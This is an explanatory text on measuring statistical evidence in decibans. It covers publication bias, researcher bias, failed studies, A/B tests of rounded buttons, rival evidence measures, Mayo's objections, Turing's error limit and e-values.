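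Weighing each study from scratch can also understate the combined evidence. Two experiments tested whether apes anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. In the first, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the expected place, and in the second, 17 of 22 did. Weighed separately, the results give +0.6 and +8.4 decibans. If the first result is used to shift the alternative hypothesis towards success rates near two-thirds, the weight of the second rises to +12.2, making the total +12.8. That total may be too high, because all but one of the apes in the second experiment had also been in the first.

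### Rounded buttons

One significant result can add little to the total weight of evidence, as a dispute about web design shows. *Curvy Digital Marketing Designs* (Biswas, Abell and Chacko, 2024) reported that people click more on rounded shapes than on square ones. Its evidence included an A/B test, in which a website shows visitors one of two versions at random. Visitors clicked in 7.2% of 445 visits with square buttons and 11.2% of 474 visits with rounded buttons, a relative increase of 55% (p = 0.037).

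Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) found this implausible in *Power Analysis is Essential*. Several of them had worked on such tests at large companies, where changes rarely move clicks by more than 2 or 3%. They ran three tests, on the websites of the theme park SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian retail chains, Obs and Obs-BYGG, each with roughly two to three million users. Clicks rose by 0.16% at SeaWorld (p = 0.20), 0.73% at Obs (p = 0.09) and 0.29% at Obs-BYGG (p = 0.60). The pooled rise was 0.21% (p = 0.08), still a null result with seven million users.

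The table gives exact weights for four possible rises, each compared with no rise at all. (The totals come from unrounded figures.)

| Rise in clicks | Original test | SeaWorld | Obs-BYGG | Obs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +9.6 | below −1,000 | below −1,000 | below −1,000 | below −1,000 |
| 2% | +0.7 | −471 | −19.9 | −12.8 | −503 |
| 0.5% | +0.2 | −12.6 | +0.3 | +5.7 | −6.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.0 | +3.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +5.1 |

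The figures in the hundreds and thousands of decibans can be read only as "overwhelming", because no normal curve is accurate that far out. The original test's +9.6 overstates the evidence, because it is calculated for a 55% rise, the size that fits the test's data best. Even taking +9.6 at face value, someone who had given a 55% rise a 1 in 1,000 chance before the test would have given it less than a 1% chance afterwards.

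The original test provided almost no evidence about any rise that practitioners would think plausible. It had a 3% chance of finding a significant increase if the true rise was 2%, compared with 2.5% if there was no effect. A test that small could reach significance only by observing a rise of about 50%, so a significant estimate would greatly exaggerate a true rise of 2%. Kohavi and colleagues put the expected exaggeration, which statisticians call the winner's curse, at about 28 times. The original paper also reported significant rises in clicks in two small laboratory studies, but all three results together provide only +2.3 decibans of evidence for a 2% rise.

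Before any of the large tests had results, Kohavi and colleagues polled 87 people with experience of A/B testing, whose median prediction was a rise of 0.1%. The combined null results are overwhelming evidence against the published claim, but they favour this far smaller rise over no effect by about 3 to 1, which is weak evidence for it (last row of the table).

Adding across a row assumes that rounding a button has the same effect on every site. The original test measured clicks on a "Contact Us" button at a start-up whose website no longer exists, while the Norwegian tests measured clicks on "add to cart". It would be odd to treat the start-up's visitors as unusual without separate evidence, though no test elsewhere could strictly rule that out. Both Norwegian tests also tried a slightly rounded button, with similar results, but Kohavi and colleagues did not count these as extra replications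 because the versions shared a control group and so were not independent.

*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large tests of four other design changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test, and finds that the previously reported effects were highly exaggerated. Even these tests lacked the statistical power to measure effects on purchases or revenue.

### When researchers turn null results into findings

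So far every report has matched the result that the study produced. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, added a term for the cases where it does not. His bias term, u, is the share of would-be null results that researchers nevertheless present as findings, whether by switching outcomes, excluding inconvenient patients or manipulating the data. He assumes that u is the same whether or not the effect exists. The factors on the odds then become:

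significant report: (power + u × (1 − power)) / (α + u × (1 − α))

null report: ((1 − u) × (1 − power)) / ((1 − u) × (1 − α))

Suppose 1,000 studies have 80% power, half of them test real effects, and u is 20%, so researchers convert 20% of null results into significant ones. The 500 studies of real effects produce 400 significant results and 100 null ones, of which researchers convert 20. The other 500 produce 25 significant results and 475 null ones, of which they convert 95. Readers therefore see 420 significant reports about real effects and 120 about absent ones, a ratio of 3.5, so a significant report is worth +5.4 decibans instead of +12.0. They also see 80 null reports about real effects and 380 about absent ones. That ratio is 1 to 4.75, the same as before conversion, so a null report is still worth −6.8 decibans.

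Conversion turns the same fifth of null results into reported findings whether or not the effect is real, so the proportions among the remaining null results don't change. Most of the converted results become false findings. The factor 1 − u, the share of null results left unconverted, cancels in the formula for a null report because it appears in both cells of the "no finding" row in the table of outcomes, which Ioannidis (2022) reprinted in *Correction* to fix a missing pair of brackets.

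A stricter significance threshold helps only up to a point. As α shrinks to zero, u remains in the denominator, so the factor cannot exceed 1/u however powerful the study. At 20% bias (u = 0.2), the limit is 5, or 7.0 decibans. Ioannidis (2007), replying to critics under the same title, concluded that a finding can be more likely true than false only if u is smaller than the prior odds.

*Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) objects that under Ioannidis's model no single study can be convincing, since even the 10% bias he assigned to large, well-designed trials cuts the factor from 16 to 5.7. It also argues that he grouped together practices that do different amounts of harm. Suppose a heart drug has no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a clear one on heart function (p = 0.001). If researchers emphasize heart function, or report nothing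 else, their evidence about heart function is still correct. The model fits only the practice of manipulating the data on deaths until p = 0.01, which makes the evidence about deaths incorrect.

The objection is sound. A fixed ceiling is also doubtful because nudging a p-value from 0.08 to 0.04 is much easier than nudging it to 0.0001, so u should be far smaller for very small p-values. Replication also raises the combined weight above the ceiling. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this case against too much pessimism in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. At 20% bias, three significant reports add up to +16.3 decibans, provided the three teams' biases are independent. Such agreement can be rare, though. Of 166 gene-disease links studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

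The null report keeps its weight only if u is the same whether or not the effect exists, which is doubtful. When an effect is real, null results tend to lie nearer the significance threshold, so researchers can more easily push them past it. If researchers turn 40% of null results into significant ones when the effect exists and 20% when it does not, the weight of a null report strengthens to −8.0 decibans.

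An example from Lakens and Etz points the same way. A study with 50 people per group has 70% power to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, so its significant and null results are worth +11.5 and −5.0 decibans. Suppose the researchers try enough analyses, or stop collecting data at a convenient enough moment, to raise the false-positive rate to 20%. Power then rises to 89%. A significant report drops to +6.5 decibans, but a null report strengthens to −8.6, because researchers who tried that hard would probably have found an effect of that size. (Lakens and Etz give a ratio of 3.56 for the significant report, but 0.89/0.20 is 4.45.)

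Ioannidis also describes a "reverse bias", in which researchers miss significant findings or bury them, as a company might do with a drug's side effects. If a fifth of significant results end up as null reports, the weight of a null report shrinks from −6.8 to −4.3 decibans. He thinks reverse bias is less common, but says there is no good large-scale evidence on how often it happens.

### Null results that nobody publishes

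Suppose researchers report results honestly but leave most null results unpublished. If publication depends only on whether a result is significant, the publication rate cancels just as 1 − u did, and each published report keeps its full weight. The literature as a whole still misleads, because readers don't subtract the weight of the missing null results. Twenty studies of a non-existent effect will typically yield one significant result and 19 null ones. At 80% power, all 20 results add up to −117 decibans. If only the significant result and one null result are published, the reader's total is +5.3.

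Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, model a scientific community that updates its belief with each published study until it accepts or rejects a claim. The community knows the studies' power and α but does not allow for missing null results. The outcome depends mainly on the average weight of evidence per published report. For a false claim tested at 80% power, that average favours the claim when null results are less than about 9% as likely to be published as significant ones. Requiring more papers before accepting the claim then does not help, because each new paper pushes belief the wrong way on average. In the model, the community accepts nearly all true claims.

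Real publication rates can be close to that limit. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative, 5 were recast as positive and 16 were not published. If researchers reported trials of a useless drug the same way, a reader who took every report at face value would gain an average of 5.9 decibans per published trial in favour of the drug. Without the recast trials, the average would be −1.3. If every trial were published accurately, it would be −5.8.

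Registration lets a reader correct for some of this. At those publication rates, a registered trial with 80% power that is never published is worth −6.1 decibans, almost as much as a published null result. This figure applies only if the reader knows that the researchers finished the trial.

The number of studies matters for the same reason when several teams study the same effect. If ten teams each run a study with 80% power, learning only that at least one result was significant adds +4.0 decibans, since that happens 40% of the time if there is no effect. Learning that exactly one was significant and nine were null adds −48.9 decibans. Ioannidis concluded that findings in crowded fields are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland reply that each significant study keeps its own weight however many others exist, and that the other teams' null results lower the total. Their arithmetic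 is right, but a reader who sees only the one significant study cannot include the null results in the total.

### When the treatment or the measurement fails

Selective analysis weakens significant reports. Poor execution mainly weakens null ones. Suppose that in 30% of studies the treatment never reaches the participants, or the instrument measures nothing useful, and that nobody notices. Such a study gives a null result 95% of the time whether or not the effect exists. If the effect exists, the probability of a null result is therefore:

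0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.425

Without an effect, the probability of a null result is still 0.95, so the factor is 0.447 and the weight falls from −6.8 to −3.5 decibans. A significant result loses much less weight, falling from +12.0 to +10.6 decibans, because a failed study seldom produces one. The table compares the two problems for studies with 80% power.

| Share of would-be null results converted, or of studies that fail | Significant report, with conversion | Null report, with conversion | Significant report, with failures | Null report, with failures |
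|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +12.0 | −6.8 | +12.0 | −6.8 |
| 10% | +7.5 | −6.8 | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| 20% | +5.4 | −6.8 | +11.1 | −4.3 |
| 30% | +4.1 | −6.8 | +10.6 | −3.5 |
| 50% | +2.3 | −6.8 | +9.3 | −2.2 |

More participants cannot make up for this. With a 30% failure rate, the factor for a null result never drops below 0.30, so a null result can lower belief by at most 5.2 decibans, even if the study has perfect power. Researchers can do more by checking that the treatment was delivered and that the instrument can detect a known effect, such as that of an established drug. If the study passes such a check, its null result regains most of its weight.

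Repeating a study helps only if the failures are independent. Ten null results from laboratories that each have an independent 30% chance of failing add up to −35 decibans. If all ten laboratories share an instrument that has a 30% chance of not working, the total is −5.2 decibans.

### Fraud and gross error

The possibility of gross error limits the weight a report can carry. Let g be the probability that a report comes from fraud, a software bug or mislabelled data, and suppose that such an error is as likely to produce this particular report as a real effect would be. The report is then at least g times as probable under the null hypothesis as it is if the effect is real, so the factor in favour of a real effect cannot exceed 1/g. A 1% chance of gross error therefore caps the weight at 20 decibans, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 caps it at 30.

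The blood pressure trial that Perneger analysed had an exact weight of +58 decibans, but this falls to +20 if there is a 1% chance of an error that could produce the same report. The same 20-deciban cap applies to null results, including the omega-3 trial for which the formula gave −1,460. The cap rises by 10 decibans if errors produce a given report only a tenth as often as the favoured hypothesis does, so it depends on what kind of result a likely error would create.

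Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, rounded the corners of its box asking for donations. The staff found the estimated effect, −15%, implausibly large. An outside statistician noticed that the rounded group's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, had drifted between 50% and 100% because of a bug. Another of Biswas and colleagues' studies, which used online advertisements, had a similar imbalance. The views were meant to be split evenly, but the rounded version received 65,495 and the square one 83,331. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 10⁴⁶⁰ tries, and the advertising system had not assigned people at random.

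Counting the people in each group takes almost no effort and raises the cap on the weight of a test's result. If one test in 100 has a serious bug and the count exposes nine in ten of these bugs, a test that passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one, so its result can provide up to 30 decibans instead of 20.

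## Is the log-likelihood ratio the right measure of evidence?

Every calculation so far has used the logarithm of the Bayes factor to measure evidence. Good defended this choice by showing that it follows from three requirements.

### Good's argument

Let W be the weight that a result E gives to a hypothesis H. Good requires that:

- W depends only on P(E | H) and P(E | not H), the probabilities of the result if H is true and if it is false.
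- W and the prior probability of H together determine the posterior probability.
- Weights add up. The weight of two results together is the weight of one plus the weight that the other has for someone who already knows the first.

The requirements about probabilities lead to the likelihood ratio. Suppose one result has a probability of 0.80 if H is true and 0.05 if it is false, and another has probabilities of 0.16 and 0.01. Both have a ratio of 16, so by Bayes' rule either would raise a belief of 20% to 80%, and they would have the same effect on any other starting belief. A result with a ratio of 10 would have a different effect, so it can't have the same weight. W must therefore change whenever the ratio changes. If W also varies smoothly with the two probabilities, it can depend only on the ratio.

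When two results are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply. If their weights are to add, a ratio of 100 must weigh twice as much as a ratio of 10, and a ratio of 1,000 three times as much. Only a logarithm meets this requirement for every ratio, and its base sets the unit.

A critic can dispute any of the three requirements. Additivity is the easiest to give up, because every measure that rises with the likelihood ratio ranks results in the same order as decibans. Someone who rejects prior probabilities for hypotheses has no reason to accept the requirement about posteriors. Statisticians called likelihoodists take this view but still measure evidence by the likelihood ratio.

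The most contested claim is that only P(E | H) and P(E | not H) matter. In the discussion of Good's paper, the statistician Herman Rubin objected that these probabilities are not well defined when a hypothesis covers several possibilities. Good agreed that they then mean something only to a Bayesian, who can average over the possibilities. He also did not think that people's probabilities are exact. *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* (Good, 2003) proposes describing an uncertain weight by a normal curve. Four independent clues, each worth 5 decibans give or take 2, then add up to 20 decibans give or take 4.

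One can also reject the claim by holding that evidence depends on results that did not occur as well as those that did. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells a story about an engineer who measures the voltages of some electron tubes with a meter that reads only up to 10. Every reading is below 10. A statistician's p-value must still allow for higher voltages that the meter would have cut off, unless the engineer had a better meter ready to use. She had one, but then discovers that it was broken that day, so the p-value changes again, although every reading would have been the same. The likelihood ratio is the same throughout. Likelihoodists and most Bayesians count this in its favour, while error statisticians such as Mayo think evidence should depend on what a method would have done with other data.

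### Rival measures

The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested measuring evidence by the rise in a hypothesis's probability, P(H | E) − P(H), or by the ratio P(H | E) / P(H). Good tests the difference on three rises of 0.25. Going from 0.50 to 0.75 takes 4.8 decibans, going from 0.75 to 1 takes infinite evidence, and going from 0.90 to 1.15 is impossible. The ratio has a similar defect, since doubling a probability from 1% to 2% takes 3.1 decibans, but doubling it from 49% to 98% takes 17.1.

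John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure in 1952 that runs from −1 to 1:

[P(E | H) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not H)]

The table shows all four measures of a significant result from a study with 80% power at α = 0.05, for readers with three different priors.

| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio | Kemeny and Oppenheim | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.9% | 12.9 points | 13.9 | 0.88 | +12.0 |
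| 50% | 94.1% | 44.1 points | 1.9 | 0.88 | +12.0 |
| 90% | 99.3% | 9.3 points | 1.1 | 0.88 | +12.0 |

The difference and the ratio vary with the reader's prior, so a journal could not print one figure for everybody. They also give different answers about which reader received the most evidence. The difference is still useful to someone about to place a bet, but it measures the change in one reader's belief, which depends on that reader's prior as well as on the study.

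Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio, so it ranks results by strength in the same order as decibans. But it isn't additive. Two significant results score 0.88 each and 0.99 together. It also compresses differences between strong results, with 20 decibans scoring 0.980 and 40 decibans scoring 0.9998. The philosopher Karl Popper also wanted a measure bounded by −1 and 1. Good replied that the weight of evidence essentially meets Popper's other demands if the bounds are made infinite.

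### Keynes's weight

Keynes's "weight", the total amount of evidence whichever way it points, might add information to a weight in decibans. Suppose 25 independent studies, each with 80% power at α = 0.05, produce 9 significant results and 16 null ones. The significant results add up to +108.4 decibans and the null results to −108.3, so the total is about zero and a reader who started at 50% stays at about 50%. Keynes's total, which ignores the signs, is 217 decibans.

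If the stated effect and no effect are the only possibilities, the 217 decibans don't change how this reader should respond to the next study. One more significant result would raise the reader's belief in the effect to 94%, as it would for someone who had never seen a study. But the 25 studies are informative about other possibilities. An effect of the stated size should have produced about 20 significant results, and no effect should have produced one or two. The results favor an effect a little over half the stated size, which the studies would have had 36% power to detect, over both by about 50 decibans. That figure somewhat overstates the support for this size, because it is the size that fits the results best. Keynes was right that a large, balanced body of evidence differs from no evidence, but using decibans to compare more effect sizes shows the difference better than adding up decibans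 without their signs.

### What is the measure for?

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, commenting on Good's paper, asked what he was supposed to do with weight of evidence. Keynes had wondered how much evidence people should gather before they act, and Seidenfeld thought Keynes's weight was a tentative attempt at an answer. Good's weight does not answer that question, because the best time to stop collecting data usually depends on more than the weights.

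Seidenfeld argued that the log-likelihood ratio also cannot settle what to believe. Suppose two trials can each succeed or fail, with a 90% chance that exactly one succeeds, a 5% chance that both do and a 5% chance that neither does. Learning that the first trial succeeded raises the probability that both succeed from 5% to 10%, a weight of +3.2 decibans, but lowers the probability that the second succeeds from 50% to 10%, a weight of −9.5 decibans. Once the first trial is known to have succeeded, however, "both succeed" and "the second succeeds" are the same claim, so the evidence seems to both support and undermine a single belief.

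Good answered that the two claims differed before the result was known and started from different odds. The weights correctly bring both to odds of 1 to 9. Seidenfeld's contradiction appears only if someone counts the result again after it has already changed the odds, even though its further weight is then zero.

Good argued that people should add the weight of evidence to their prior log-odds, then use the resulting odds and the stakes to reach a decision. A judge stops hearing evidence at odds of a million to one because more evidence is not worth the time. On this view, weight alone determines neither what to believe nor when to stop gathering evidence. That does not seem to be a defect, since a measure that determined both would have to include the reader's prior and the stakes, and would no longer describe the evidence.

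### Mayo's objections

Mayo thinks data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. In the blog post *TragiComedy hour*, she attacks treating a study like a diagnostic test. People who do this usually imagine drawing a null hypothesis from an urn in which, say, half the hypotheses are true, and they give the one drawn a 50% probability of being true. Mayo calls this a fallacy because 50% is the probability of drawing a true hypothesis, not the probability that a particular hypothesis, such as one about the bending of light, is true. Nobody knows the true percentage either, and researchers could describe the urn in many ways to get the figure they want.

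She adds that in a field where nearly every null hypothesis is false, most significant results will be correct even if researchers test badly. Advising researchers to study only likely hypotheses would reward safe work. Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, spent ten years on failed experiments before transmitting a prion.

These are good reasons to distrust a posterior probability that rests on an imaginary urn, but they concern the prior odds, which the weight of evidence leaves out. A significant result with 80% power is worth +12.0 decibans no matter which urn the hypothesis came from. A result from a test with power equal to α is worth 0 decibans, even in a field where almost every tested effect is real. Mayo's further complaint, that screening reduces results to "significant" or "not significant", is fair for verdict weights but doesn't apply to exact ones.

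The same distinction answers Mayo's argument in *Frequentstein's Bride* (2017) against using power/α as evidence. She takes a one-sided test at α = 0.025 in which the estimate falls exactly on the threshold, 1.96 standard errors above zero. The test has 99.9% power to detect an effect of 4.96 standard errors, so power/α is 40, or 16 decibans in favour of that effect. Mayo calls this absurd, because 1.96 is closer to 0 than to 4.96. She is right that the estimate favours 0 over 4.96. The 16 decibans are only the verdict weight, and the exact weight is −11.2 decibans.

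Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, raises the deeper problem that the two hypotheses need not cover all the possibilities, which Turing had admitted in his cipher example. Observing one white swan infinitely favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly shows that the figure is 90%. If 30 swans in a sample of 100 were white, the evidence would still favour 90% over 0%, but it would favour 30% over 90% by 448 decibans.

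Mayo's example is a test of whether the average temperature of a body of water exceeds 150°F. The sample average is 152, with a standard error of 1. If the true average were 151, a sample average below 152 would occur 84% of the time, so the claim "above 151" has a severity of 84%. For "above 153" the severity is only 16%. The data nevertheless favour exactly 153 over exactly 150 by 6.5 decibans. Someone who concluded from this that the temperature is at least 153 would make the mistake she warns about. The weight is correct, but 152 fits the data better than either 150 or 153.

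Severity also applies to null results. If an effect as large as planned would probably have produced a larger estimate than the one observed, the data are evidence that the true effect is smaller. For the hydroxychloroquine trial, the claim that the effect is smaller than planned has a severity of 99.7%, and the weight for the planned effect was −14.4 decibans. For the fetal surgery trial, the same claim has a severity of only 71%, and the weight was +7.0 decibans. Severity concerns every effect below the planned one, while the weight compares the planned effect with zero, but the two methods lead to compatible conclusions in both trials.

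Data dredging is a harder objection to answer. A researcher who finds no overall benefit from a drug might search the data until some subgroup shows one. The likelihood ratio for that subgroup is the same as if the researcher had named it in advance. Mayo compares this to a marksman who fires at a wall and then draws a target around the tightest cluster of holes. A Bayesian can reply that a benefit in that subgroup had a low prior probability, but Mayo thinks the fault lies instead in the test's inability to detect errors.

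The reply works better than she allows if readers can see the whole search. Suppose the researcher tests 20 separate subgroups, each with 80% power at α = 0.05, and gets one significant result and 19 null ones, which is what chance produces on average. Consider the hypothesis that the drug works in exactly one subgroup, with each equally likely to be the one. Its Bayes factor is the average over the subgroups:

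(1 × 16 + 19 × 0.21) / 20 = 1.0

The search has therefore yielded 0 decibans of evidence that the drug works in one of the subgroups. As with Browner and Newman's 50 substances, the winning subgroup keeps its +12.0 decibans but starts from a lower prior, here a twentieth as large, or 13 decibans lower. If the researcher conceals the other 19 results, readers cannot do this calculation, so Mayo's complaint still applies.

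### How often strong evidence is wrong

Mayo's general charge is that Bayes factors do not control error rates, but a theorem of Turing's limits how often they can strongly favour a false hypothesis. It states that the factor in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. The factor can never be negative, so if it reached 100 (20 decibans) in more than one study in 100, those studies alone would push the average above 1. A false hypothesis can therefore gain 20 decibans or more in at most one study in 100, and 30 or more in at most one in 1,000. Good includes this rule in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* and says that a colleague, G. C. Wall, pointed it out to him in 1949.

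The rule also limits how often null results are misleading. If an effect of the stated size exists, a study will yield 20 decibans or more of evidence against it at most one time in 100.

Such errors are usually much rarer than the limit. For a normally distributed estimate and one stated effect size, the chance of 20 decibans in favour of a non-existent effect is at most about 1 in 830, whatever the study's power. But weak evidence in the wrong direction is common. Good called Turing's rule for the scatter of the weights "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily this happens.

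The proof of the limit requires the null hypothesis to be exact and true, but the alternative can be an average over many effect sizes, as long as the researcher fixes their weights before seeing the data. Chugg and colleagues confirm that the limit holds for every Bayes factor against a single exact null hypothesis. Mayo's objection that it holds only for two exact hypotheses, one of which must be true, is therefore too strict. Mayo is right that both must be chosen in advance, because a researcher who picks the alternative to fit the data loses the guarantee. When the null hypothesis covers a range, such as "the drug does no good and may do harm", the average of 1 generally holds only across the whole range, and strong misleading evidence can be more common at some points within it.

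### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a researcher analyses the accumulated data after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level. If there is no effect, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With no limit on the number of batches, a false positive is eventually certain. Interpreting a p-value therefore requires knowing when the researcher would have stopped.

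A likelihood ratio does not need to be adjusted for the stopping rule. Bayarri and colleagues explain that the rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under both hypotheses, so the constant cancels. Mayo accepts the algebra but points out that optional stopping still increases the chance of ending up with misleading evidence.

Checking the evidence repeatedly as data are collected raises the risk of being misled, but only up to the same limit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of the factor ever reaching 100 in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1 in 100, however much data is collected. A researcher could throw Good's fair die until the evidence for loading reached 20 decibans, a factor of 100, and would succeed in between 0.5% and 1% of attempts. For a normally distributed estimate, checking after every observation can raise the risk from at most 1 in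 830 to nearly 1 in 100.

Mayo also writes that a researcher who ignores the sampling plan can always find strong evidence against a true null hypothesis. This is true if the researcher keeps resetting the alternative to the latest estimate, but false if the alternative is fixed at the start, because of Ville's limit.

### E-values

Since about 2020, statisticians have built a theory of testing on the property Turing noticed. An e-value is any nonnegative score computed from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against an exact null hypothesis is an example.

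Chugg and colleagues explain e-values as winnings. A statistician starts with $1 and bets on the data in a way that would bring no profit on average if the null hypothesis were true. Turning $1 into $100 would then take remarkable luck, so it is evidence against the null hypothesis. The e-value is 100, which is 20 decibans on a logarithmic scale. If the statistician bets the winnings on the next study, the e-values multiply, so their decibans add as weights of evidence do.

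They describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.10, after which the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. The researchers can't validly pool all 80 and recalculate the p-value in the usual way, because they recruited the extra patients only because the first result was promising. Even if the boss changes his mind and the trial stops at 50, the original p-value is no longer strictly valid, because a slightly different result would have led to 80. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the e-value from the first 50 patients by the e-value from the next 30.

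*Safe Testing* (2019) proves that the error limit still holds if researchers keep adding studies until the product of the e-values reaches their target. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this "optional continuation", as distinct from stopping partway through a single stream of data, and notes that it is common in meta-analyses that grow as more countries run trials of the same drug. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) shows that e-values also provide an error guarantee when researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data, which ordinary p-values do not.

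The theory helps less with null results. A small e-value need not favour the null hypothesis, because a bettor may win nothing by being too cautious. Someone who never risks the dollar ends with an e-value of 1 whether or not the null is true. An e-value of 1/100 can be read as −20 decibans only if its reciprocal is a valid e-value against the alternative and a person might actually believe the alternative.

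Chugg and colleagues use a file of supposedly random bits to show why belief in the rival hypothesis matters. If the compression program zip shortens the file by 10 bits, the evidence against the hypothesis that the bits are fair coin flips is a factor of 1,024, or 30 decibans. But the rival is a complicated distribution implied by zip's code, and nobody thinks it produced the file.

Researchers can also convert a p-value into an e-value with the curve k × p^(k − 1), provided they fix k in advance. Sellke and colleagues used the same curve to derive their limit. With k at 1/2, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of 2.2, or 3.5 decibans, just below their limit of 3.9. Chugg and colleagues warn that e-values obtained this way usually grow slowly when there is a real effect. They also acknowledge that one dataset and one null hypothesis allow many different e-values, so the result depends on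 the analyst's choice of bet, much as a Bayes factor depends on the choice of alternative.

### Three or more hypotheses

With only two hypotheses, evidence against one is evidence for the other. With more, "not H" is a mixture of rivals, and the probability of the evidence if H is false is an average over them:

P(E | not H) = the sum, over all rivals, of (rival's share of the belief in "not H") × P(E | rival)

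Good sees weight of evidence mainly as a way to compare pairs of hypotheses. He gives the example of a trial in which the evidence strongly favours guilt until somebody suggests that the accused was framed. Suppose police find the victim's blood in the accused's car, and the probability of this is 0.9 if he is guilty, 0.9 if he was framed and 0.001 if he had no connection with the crime. The weight in favour of guilt then depends on the prior probability that he was framed, given that he is innocent.

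| Framing's share of "not guilty" | P(blood, if not guilty) | Weight for "guilty" over "not guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0010 | +29.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.0019 | +26.8 |
| 1% | 0.0100 | +19.5 |
| 10% | 0.0909 | +10.0 |

Two jurors can agree on the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis and still disagree by almost 20 decibans about its overall weight for guilt. They would agree on the weight between each pair of hypotheses, which is +29.5 decibans for guilt over no connection and 0 for guilt over framing.

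The shares also change as evidence arrives. A juror who initially gave framing a 1% share of "not guilty" should raise that share to 90% after the blood is found in the car. Suppose police then find blood in the accused's house, and this discovery has the same three probabilities as the first and is independent of it under each hypothesis. It adds only 0.5 decibans in favour of guilt, compared with 19.5 for the first discovery.

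Just as oddly, a null result can make a small effect more probable. In the earlier example with 63 people per group and an estimate of 0.1, suppose a reader gives no effect a 50% probability and divides the rest equally among effects of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The result raises the probability of no effect from 50% to 73% and that of an effect of 0.2 from 17% to 24%. The weight for 0.2 over zero is exactly 0 decibans, but the weight for 0.2 over the other three possibilities combined is +2.1, because the study has nearly ruled out the two larger effects.
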